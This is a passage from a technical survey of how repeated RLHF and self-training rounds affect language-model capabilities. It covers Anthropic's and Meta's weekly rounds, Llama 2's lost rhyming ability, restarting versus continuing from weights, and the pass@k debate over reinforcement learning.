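Bai and colleagues began repeating RLHF because their preference models became unreliable when scoring very good answers. They had tested this by splitting their comparison data in half and training a preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the other served only as a check. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, but then the model supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimisation. They attributed this to a shortage of excellent answers in the comparison data.

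Their solution, which they called iterated online RLHF, was to collect judgments on better answers:

1. Train the best assistant possible with RLHF and let crowdworkers talk to it.
2. At each turn of the conversation, show the crowdworker two answers and record which one is better. The assistant has trained for high scores, so most of these comparisons are between good answers.
3. Mix the new comparisons with all the old ones and train new preference models.
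4. Train new assistants against the new preference models, then return to the first step.

Anthropic did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. It added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons it already had from earlier models.

Bai and colleagues note that their "online" training differs from the usual kind, in which one model keeps learning as data arrives. They write, "we retrain a new model per iteration". Every run started from the same context-distilled model, one training stage after the base model, rather than from the previous week's weights.

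Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but the newer assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter assistants. The first was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers by the context-distilled model. The second was trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally among that dataset, the weekly rounds, and an intermediate dataset of answers that an early preference model had picked as the best of several samples. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

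The two runs had the same starting weights and the same amount of data, so the improvement must have come from what was in the data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers probably became more skilled during the project, so the later comparisons may contain better judgments as well as better answers.

The test measured which assistant people preferred, not general capability. Most of the paper's other results come from assistants trained on data collected before the weekly rounds, so the favourable scores on knowledge and programming tests are weak evidence of how five weeks of repeated training affected capability.

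Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF would limit the range of comparisons the next round could collect, because it tends to make a model's answers more alike. Restarting from the base model doesn't remove this problem, because the narrowed model still writes the answers that crowdworkers judge. To partly remedy this, Anthropic deployed several assistants at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. The judgments got harder as the answers improved. The final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the first dataset, 70% from the intermediate one and 67% from the weekly rounds.

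### How Llama 2-Chat got worse at rhyme

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar weekly routine at Meta. Meta started with an SFT model trained on 27,540 demonstrations and then produced five RLHF versions of the assistant, V1 to V5. Annotators compared more than a million pairs of answers, and Meta used these comparisons to train steadily better reward models, with separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

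Up to V4, Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling after SFT. The latest model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the next version was trained to imitate the best one. After V4, they added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models were trained on its selected answers, so anything missing from those answers could have affected models of every size.

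In the early versions, the selected answers came only from the version immediately before, so V3 trained only on samples from V2. Touvron and colleagues saw continuous improvement overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The original training data did include some rhyme, since the paper's example of a good demonstration is a rhyming poem about the first ten chemical elements.

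For later versions, Touvron and colleagues added the best samples from all earlier rounds, including those used for V1 and V2. They report that this brought considerable improvements and solved the problem. However, they had noticed the loss by reading answers, and they published no figures for the loss or the repair. Readers therefore cannot tell how much worse V3 was at rhyme, or whether it had lost other skills that nobody checked.

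Meanwhile, the measures that Meta tracked between versions were improving. After V3, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. The comparison used 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, and probably few of them asked for verse. Meta also had annotators compare each new version with the previous one to make sure it was no worse, but they could easily have preferred V3 overall even if its poems were worse.

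The evidence that each version restarted is a passing remark. In a discussion of how much randomness to use when sampling answers, Touvron and colleagues mention "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". If so, V3 did not inherit V2's weights, and its trouble with rhyme must have come from its training data. They suggest research on forgetting to understand the loss, but V3 would not have forgotten anything from the earlier rounds, and it never trained on the samples used for V1.

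In this remark, "base model" could mean the SFT model instead of the pretrained one. The argument about V3 holds either way, because both are fixed starting points. The successful repair is weaker evidence for a restart, since adding old samples could also have helped a model that had continued from V2's weights.

### How a loss can pass through the data

A made-up example shows how a skill can fade even when every round starts from undamaged weights. In it, 20% of an assistant's poems rhyme, and the reward model scores the others slightly higher, perhaps because rhyme sometimes forces an awkward word. Selection then multiplies the odds of a rhymed poem by 0.7. A reward gap of only 0.36 points is enough to do this if selection weights each answer by the exponential of its reward.

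The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. If each new model reproduces the mix of poems it trained on, the odds after n rounds are

$$0.25 \times 0.7^n$$

The share of poems that rhyme falls to 14.9% after one round, 10.9% after two, 7.9% after three and 0.7% after ten, although the base model could still rhyme as well as ever.

Pooling slows this down. The second row of the table assumes each round trains on equal amounts of selected data from every round so far. In the third row, half of every training set is the newest selected data and the other half is human writing in which 20% of the poems rhyme.

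| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest samples only | 14.9% | 10.9% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| Samples pooled from all rounds | 14.9% | 12.9% | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Half newest samples, half human writing | 17.4% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 15.8% |

Rhymes still become rarer when the data is pooled, because every batch in the pool has gone through the same biased selection at least once. Choosing the best answers again from all the samples collected so far gives almost the same figures for the first three rounds. Adding human writing stops the decline at about 15.8%, because it brings in new rhymes at a constant rate. Meta's repair may have worked better than the second row suggests, because its reward models also changed between versions and a later one may have scored rhyme higher.

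The example is exaggerated in one respect, because a real training set might contain too few poems to have much effect on how the model writes them. A model restarted from the base model would then write poems as the base model does, and the skill would return without any training aimed at it. In a continued round, the model would instead write them as the previous assistant did. Restarting therefore protects skills that the data barely affect, but not skills for which the data contain bad examples.

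Experimental evidence suggests that a model's answers alone can pass on most of what it has learned to a fresh copy. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) describes a method in which a model repeatedly trains on its own answers to reasoning problems, without any reward. The researchers froze the trained model, reset a second copy to the original weights, and trained that copy on the frozen model's answers. On first attempts, it scored 24 points higher than a copy trained on the original model's answers and almost exactly the same as a model trained with the method itself. The answers passed on a gain in this experiment, but they could also pass on a loss.

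*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), a study of models trained on their own output, also supports the idea that selection narrows the data. In small experiments with an image-generation method, a model retrained only on reward-selected samples came to produce little except the highest-reward kind. When real data was included, the model stayed stable and still favoured high-reward samples, much as in the third row of the table.

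In the experiments in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), however, fresh data slowed the decline in variety but did not stop it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) also calls real data a partial remedy, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. In the rhyme example, the reward model would then score rhymed poems higher than unrhymed ones in some rounds.

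### Restarting compared with continuing

The strongest evidence that restarting protects general capability comes from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2 models on mathematics and programming problems with a method similar to rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote many solutions, an automatic check kept the correct ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on those. The fine-tuned model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

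An earlier version of the method had continued training from the latest weights. Singh and colleagues found that restarting from the base model gave similar results on the trained tasks but "much better transfer performance on held-out tasks". Even with restarts, the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. They suspect that the models were overfitting to a small set of training problems.

Other comparisons mostly cover the skills the researchers were training. *Interactive Evolution* (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on agent tasks, mathematics and logic. Its average score was 58.7% when each round restarted from Llama 2-Chat and 53.3% when each continued from the previous round's model. *RLoop* (2025) divided reinforcement learning into rounds of 200 steps and prepared a new starting model before each one. Performance kept rising over these rounds but deteriorated in a single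 uninterrupted run.

Restarting usually goes together with pooling, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helps. *SELF* (2023) separates them in a test on school mathematics. The starting model solved 24.5% of the problems. Training on the data from all rounds raised this to 27.7% when restarting and to 27.2% when continuing from the latest weights. Continuing with only the newest data raised it to 24.9%. Most of the difference in this small experiment came from the choice of data, not the starting weights. But the test covered only the skill being trained, and Singh and colleagues found that the benefit of restarting was in other skills.

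A model can improve at the trained skill without pooling. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) replaced the entire dataset with new solutions in every round and kept its size constant, and reasoning still improved meaningfully. This is consistent with Meta's experience, since V3 was also better than V2 overall.

The model a round restarts from may also matter. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that runs starting from an SFT model reached on average 96% of the performance of runs starting from the base model. The researchers think that patterns from the earlier training had constrained what the model could learn. In the RLHF simulations of Wolf and colleagues, restarting was the most robust choice, but they point out that it gives up any gains that further optimisation of the latest model might have brought. Even with restarts and all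 the preference data, improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

If most of the value of repeated rounds comes from the data, a single round on the final dataset should do about as well as the whole series. *ABot-ER* (2026) tested this on a model that answers questions about images and video for robots. The paper compared one pass over the final dataset with a chain of six rounds that ended in the same pass. Both started from the same earlier checkpoint, and the chain had five times as much post-training. The single pass averaged 60.0 over 12 benchmarks, and the chain averaged 60.1.

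The two models had different strengths, though. The single-round model was slightly better at answering questions and nearly 3 points better at planning in one go. The six-round model was 3 and 5 points better on two tests in which the model plans while interacting with its surroundings. A single round therefore matched six only on average, and only because the developers already had the data that the earlier rounds had helped them build.

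### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta made this division of labour more systematic in Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. It went through six rounds, each with new human preferences and new answers from the latest models. Meta describes each part of a round as follows:

- **Reward model.** Training starts from the pretrained checkpoint and uses all the preference data collected so far, apart from pairs in which the two answers were of similar quality.
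- **Rejection sampling.** The best recent assistant typically writes 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model picks one.
- **SFT.** The pretrained checkpoint trains on the selected answers, along with other synthetic data and a small amount of human writing.
- **DPO.** The SFT model trains mainly on the newest preference pairs.

Meta's description of Llama 3 implies that each round restarts from the pretrained model. Meta describes SFT as training the pretrained checkpoint and applies the same recipe six times, but, as with Llama 2, it doesn't list the starting weights for each round.

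The two rules for preference data suit different purposes. A reward model has to score all sorts of answers, good and bad, so old comparisons remain useful, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. DPO changes the probabilities of the specific answers in its training pairs. Old pairs may contain answers that the current model would rarely write, so training on them does less to correct its mistakes.

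Meta also took precautions within each round. At each stage (reward modeling, SFT and DPO), it averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. During DPO, it added a loss term to keep the probability of the preferred answer from falling, because DPO can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers.

Meta changed the mix of SFT data from round to round, adjusting topics, difficulty and quality to improve results across many benchmarks. The final mix was about 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, and 15% code. The rest was exam-style questions, other languages and long documents.

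When Meta ran SFT on short texts alone, the model lost much of the ability to handle long documents that it had gained in pretraining. Making long documents 0.1% of the data gave the best balance between long and short tasks. Restarting from the pretrained checkpoint does not prevent this kind of loss, because a single SFT stage is enough to cause it. Meta avoided it by testing how well the model handled long documents and then changing the data.

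Selection also caused a problem when Meta at one point kept only code examples that earlier Llama models had rated as both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed too many hard problems. Meta then had the answers to some of the hardest problems revised until they passed the filter. The decline resembles Llama 2's loss of rhyming ability, except that it showed up in benchmark scores.

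In early rounds, Meta also found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its training answers. It removed or rebalanced them so that the next model would not learn the same habits again.

The versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved considerably at programming when they trained on answers from a larger model. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, had no better model to learn from, and early experiments showed that training it on its own generated code data didn't help and could even make it worse.

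Meta then added feedback from running the code. The model wrote a solution along with tests for it, and software checked the syntax and ran the tests. If something failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Meta trained only on conversations in which the code eventually passed every check, about a million in total. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The errors gave the model information that was not in its own first answers, which probably explains why this data helped when unchecked answers had not. Most qualities of prose, such as rhyme and tone, have no such automatic test, so Meta still had to rely on people and reward models to judge them.

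### The missing scores between rounds

Neither Anthropic nor Meta published scores on a broad set of capability tests for every round. Anthropic tracked its weekly updated assistants by crowdworkers' preferences. Meta tracked Llama 2-Chat by reward scores and win rates, and the roughly 4,000 prompts in its human evaluation included none on coding or reasoning. For Llama 3, Meta gave detailed benchmark results for the finished models but not for each of the six rounds. Outsiders can't run the missing tests because the intermediate models are not public.

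*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026), a preprint on the research repository Zenodo, argues that this is a general problem. According to the preprint, researchers have often compared models before and after one round but have rarely tracked capability through several rounds, although that is how developers work. It also calls for separate scores for each capability, comparisons between training algorithms, tests of rare skills, and research into why particular parts of a model forget. It proposes running several rounds of RLHF on an open base model, with a wide set of tests after each round.

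The preprint is a proposal and reports no results, so it is not evidence that capability declines from round to round. It also describes the usual practice as updating the same model repeatedly, which fits continued rounds better than the restarted rounds of Anthropic and Meta. But the gap is real. Thede and colleagues compare their study with 13 earlier studies of forgetting, grouped under headings such as instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and none of the headings indicates how often the training was repeated. The request for tests of rare skills is also well founded, since rhyme was such a skill.

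The closest measurements so far cover the skills that developers were trying to improve. *ABot-ER* gives scores on five skills for each of its six rounds, some restarted and some continued. Between the first and second rounds, the score for pointing to the right place in an image rose from 50.6 to 57.4, while the other four fell by 1 to 3 points. Its developers report that such trade-offs were frequent. They changed the test conditions over time, so scores from rounds far apart are not strictly comparable.

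*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) followed another model for eight rounds. Its score on one visual mathematics test fell from 27.3 in the fifth round to 23.7 in the eighth, while its score on another rose from 63.2 to 64.3. The researchers attribute the fall to the training questions that the system generated for itself, as the share of good ones dropped from 68.5% to 43.6%.

An experiment like the one in the Zenodo preprint could settle more if it varied the starting weights and the data separately. Some models would restart from the base model each round, while others would continue from the previous round's weights. Within each group, some would train on only the newest data and others on data from all rounds. If a rare skill faded only in the models that continued, the cause would be carrying weights over between rounds. If it also faded in restarted models trained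 on only the newest data, but not in those trained on pooled data, the results would provide the figures missing from Meta's explanation for the lost rhymes.

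## Repeated self-training on the same weights

Restarting every round from the base model takes time, and many researchers skip it. They collect the latest model's answers to a set of problems, keep the good ones and continue training the same weights on them. Both the weights and the data then come from the previous round, so a loss of capability can carry over through either.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress*, ran the clearest early test of where this leads. Their procedure needs a base model and a set of problems with known answers:

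1. Fine-tune the base model on the dataset's own solutions. Call the result M1.
2. Sample 50 answers to each training problem from the latest model, and check each final answer against the known one.
3. Build a new training set from those answers alone.
4. Train the latest model on that set, then return to step 2.

The experiments used three variants of self-training. Iterative SFT trains the model to reproduce its own correct answers. Iterative DPO pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same problem. The third variant alternates between SFT and DPO from one iteration to the next.

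The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The tasks were CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). Each cell in the table below gives M1's accuracy in percent, then the best accuracy of any later iteration and the variant that reached it.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
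|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 (alternating) | 73.4 → 79.9 (DPO) | 75.4 → 80.5 (alternating) |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 (SFT) | 61.8 → 72.8 (alternating) | 66.4 → 73.3 (alternating) |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 (SFT) | 11.6 → 17.6 (alternating) | 15.3 → 18.7 (SFT) |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 (DPO) | 35.2 → 37.0 (DPO) | 44.2 → 46.4 (DPO) |

Every model improved on every task, though Llama-3-8B solved only 11 more of the 500 MBPP problems. The best scores slightly overstate the method's benefit, because each is the highest of several that Wu and colleagues measured on the test problems. Accuracy levelled off or slipped after four or five iterations.

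### More reliable but less varied

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the later versions of Mistral-7B could solve any problems that M1 could not. They collected the test problems that a later model solved and M1 failed when each model gave only its default answer. M1 solved nearly all of these problems when they sampled up to 64 answers to each. They concluded that self-training had hardly taught the model to solve new problems, and had mostly made it better at picking the right answer from those it could already give.

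That still helps users. If M1 gets a problem right on 5% of tries, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64, but a person who asks once will usually get a wrong answer. The CommonsenseQA results are weak evidence, because each question has five options and random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 64 tries. The results for mathematics and programming are more convincing.

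The gains came with a loss of variety. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem at every iteration. They measured variety of wording by counting the different runs of one to five words, and variety of meaning by how far apart a separate language model placed the answers. For mathematics, they also measured the share of equations that were unique. Variety declined on every measure in all three variants, among both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT.

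To test transfer, they trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating variant got markedly worse at algebra as the iterations went on. Iterative DPO got better, but unevenly, which Wu and colleagues measured with

$$\text{group disparity}=\frac{\text{accuracy on Level 1}-\text{accuracy on Level 5}}{\text{accuracy on Level 1}}$$

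Level 1 is the easiest. The disparity grew in all three variants, and Wu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO improved performance on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. But a growing disparity shows only that the hard problems gained proportionally less, not that the model got worse at them. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on Level 1 and from 10% to 11% on Level 5, the disparity would grow from 0.83 to 0.84 even though the model had improved at both.

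### Broad benchmarks after each iteration

School mathematics and algebra are closely related, so that experiment is only a mild test of general capability. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) published scores on tasks much further from their training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer to produce a model called M1. M1 then wrote and graded four answers to each new prompt. They trained M1 with DPO on its highest- and lowest-graded answers to produce M2, then repeated these steps from M2's weights to produce M3.

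The training worked on its own terms. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time for M1, 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The answers also more than doubled in length, which tends to please such judges. Scores on nine other benchmarks moved the other way (the last row is their plain average):

| Benchmark | Base model | M1 (SFT) | M2 (first DPO) | M3 (second DPO) |
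|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.2 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 57.4 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.7 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.8 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
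| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 60.2 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 25.3 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| Average | 63.1 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

Seven of the nine scores fell in the first DPO iteration and again in the second, so Yuan and colleagues understate the decline when they write that their models "mostly tend to maintain performance". The MMLU score did not change, so checking it alone would have missed the decline. They point out that several of these tests compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed options, so the scores may not reflect what it can do when it writes an answer. But scores also fell on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to write its answers.

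The average score dropped by 1.5 points in the first DPO iteration and 1.1 in the second. In this case, the first drop was a fair estimate of the second.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares three training methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. The methods are DPO; IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers; and the paper's own method, SPPO, which sets separate targets for raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of the other. The researchers ran three iterations with 20,000 new prompts in each, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They also ran SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The averages cover six benchmarks, including GSM8K.

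| Method and model | Average at start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | GSM8K, start and iterations 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral-7B | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 64.5 | 41.9, 40.3, 40.0, 32.3 |
| IPO, Mistral-7B | 65.7 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 41.9, 43.8, 39.2, 37.5 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 41.9, 43.8, 44.4, 42.7 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 75.9, 75.4, 75.1, 74.9 |

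These results give much less support to the idea that the effects of one iteration predict those of several. Under DPO, Mistral's mathematics score fell by 2 points over the first two iterations and by almost 8 more in the third. Under IPO, the average score rose in the first iteration and then fell by more than it had risen. Llama-3-8B's average score rose in every iteration, but more than half of the total gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the model's mathematics score declined slightly throughout.

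Other experiments also had uneven results across benchmarks. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a six-benchmark average of 69.9 after one iteration, 69.0 after two and 68.7 after three. One benchmark, which dropped from 73.7 to 65.8, accounts for the whole decline. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), four rounds of self-play steadily raised scores on PIQA, OpenBookQA and the reading test BoolQ, while other scores fell.

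### A leash that moves with the model

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports the most favourable result. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model and then ran three iterations of DPO, each starting from the latest weights. They published no academic scores for the separate iterations, but over all three the average on six academic benchmarks rose from 63.5 to 66.0, with small losses on the two programming tests. An ordinary single pass of DPO reached 65.8, so repetition added little to the academic average, but it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.5% to 31.3%. Continuing from the latest weights instead of restarting halved the training time, and the researchers saw no regression from it. They also mention that they could have reached a win rate of nearly 45%, but with a significant drop in academic performance.

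One detail of their recipe may have helped. They carried the weights forward but kept the original SFT model as DPO's reference in every iteration. SPPO instead measures each iteration against the model from the one before, so the leash moves along with the model. If every iteration reaches its ideal solution, the reweightings multiply, and after T iterations

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\right)$$

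where π₀ is the starting model and r_t is the reward in iteration t. If the reward stays the same, three iterations are equivalent to one with β cut to a third. In the career-advice example, suppose one iteration raises numbered lists from half of the answers to 90%. With a moving reference, a second iteration raises them to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. With a fixed reference they stay at 90% however often the developer repeats the training.

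A moving reference explains how three iterations can cause far more drift than one, even when the developer leaves every setting unchanged. Other factors must matter too, since SPPO uses a moving reference and still lost the least capability in its own paper's comparison.

### Longer chains

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, went beyond three iterations by chaining ten training campaigns of 20 steps each, with each campaign continuing from an earlier one's weights. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming, with a reward based only on whether the code passed. Most runs used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

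Within single training campaigns, performance on the rewarded skill rose and then collapsed. In one uninterrupted 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 25% of problems to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to almost none. The tasks never changed, so the model was not forgetting one task while learning another. Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation, in which the model comes to rely on a narrow set of brittle habits that happen to earn reward. Penalties that kept the model close to its earlier weights did not prevent the collapse.

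The choice of checkpoint passed from each campaign to the next made a large difference. After ten campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the larger model solved 11.8% of problems on average. When Lin passed on the best checkpoint from each campaign instead of the last, and shortened the next campaign accordingly, the model ended at 22.2%. A model trained with GRPO ended at 20.7% without this change. Under both algorithms, though, the model lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical campaign. The experiments used small models and an algorithm known to be unstable, so the size of the collapse may not be the same under developers' own training recipes.

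Repetitive training questions may also cause declines. *R-Diverse* (2026) tracks R-Zero, a self-play system that generates its own mathematics problems, over five iterations. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth. A modified system that penalises questions resembling earlier ones kept improving throughout. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also reports a drop in AlpacaEval win rate at the third iteration, and suggests that using new prompts each time might have helped.

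### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

The finding that M1 could already solve the "improved" problems came back on a larger scale in 2025, as a dispute about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It turns on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

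$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers estimate it by sampling n answers, of which c are correct, and working out how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@k falls. For example, if a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@100 is nearly 100%. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on five of the problems and drops it to zero on the other five, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@100 falls to 50%.

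Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this in models for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they had started from caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through a single run, training it on competition problems from Omni-MATH:

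| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Nearly all the gain in pass@1 on Omni-MATH came early in training, while most of the loss in pass@256 came late. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The last 150 raised pass@1 by about one point and lowered pass@256 by almost three. A developer who judged the method by the first third of training would therefore have expected it to improve pass@1 with almost no loss in pass@256. This was one long run rather than a series of rounds.

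On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 with enough attempts and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's answers to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain how many problems it can solve. They concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

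Liu and colleagues replied the same year with ProRL. They trained for much longer and reported that models learned to solve problems the base model could not. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two results. They note that ProRL's gains came on tasks the base model was bad at, where it had little ability to lose. It has much more to lose on familiar mathematics, where the losses can hide the gains.

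Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on easy problems, hard problems or the full MATH dataset, then tested it with 128 attempts per problem. Training on easy problems lowered its score on all three tests, by 1.8 to 4.7 points, and training on the full dataset lowered it by 0.9 to 5.1. Training on hard problems changed the score little, from 0.9 points lower to 1.1 higher. When they extended the training on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048, the model kept solving more of the problems it had never solved before training, but it forgot how to solve others and its overall score fell.

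*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why forgetting tends to outweigh learning. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate on that problem is roughly 12.5%, and its pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In the paper's experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

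They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so retesting the base model without any training would also produce some "new" solutions. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct answer among the eight. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

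Training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 checkpoints. Its GSM8K score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try per problem, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. They still agree with Yue and colleagues about the mechanism, because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake grew no clearer during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers evidence against this view, identifying 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning at the start of training but a significant one by the end.

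As of late 2026, the strong claim that this kind of training can never add anything looks wrong. There is better support for the observation behind it, that long training often makes a model lose some of the solutions it could previously find on tasks it already does well.

### What pass@k shows about generality

A high pass@k means that at least one of k sampled answers is likely to be correct, which is useful when software can check hundreds of attempts, as it can for code. Someone who reads only one answer is better off with the trained model, even if its pass@256 is lower.

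The tests in the dispute cover mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, usually the same kind of task as the training, so they don't measure general capability in the broad sense. A model could keep its pass@256 on mathematics but lose its ability to use French, or write worse verse, as Llama 2-Chat once did. A fall in pass@k also doesn't prove that an ability is gone. If training reduces the rate of a solution from one attempt in 100 to one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 256 attempts drops from 92% to under 3%, but a different prompt or a little retraining might bring it back.

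Pass@k matters most for repeated rounds because it predicts what the next round can learn. Self-training reinforces only the correct answers that the model produces, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct sample offers no successful reasoning to reinforce. With eight samples, a solution that the model finds on 10% of attempts appears at least once 57% of the time, and one that it finds on 1% of attempts appears 8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems at risk are those the base model solves only occasionally, and recommends counting how many of them the model can no longer solve after training instead of looking only at the final score. A round that continues from the trained weights inherits those losses and has few correct samples from which to undo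 them, whereas a round that restarts from the base model gets its rare solutions back.

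## Learning new tasks in sequence: SFT compared with reinforcement learning

Self-training repeats one kind of task, but developers also train a finished assistant's weights further to add a different skill, such as a medical one. In the second half of 2025, three research groups reported that models lost much less general capability when such skills were added with reinforcement learning than with SFT. The groups disagree about the reason, and later experiments have complicated the ranking.

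### Seven tasks, one after another

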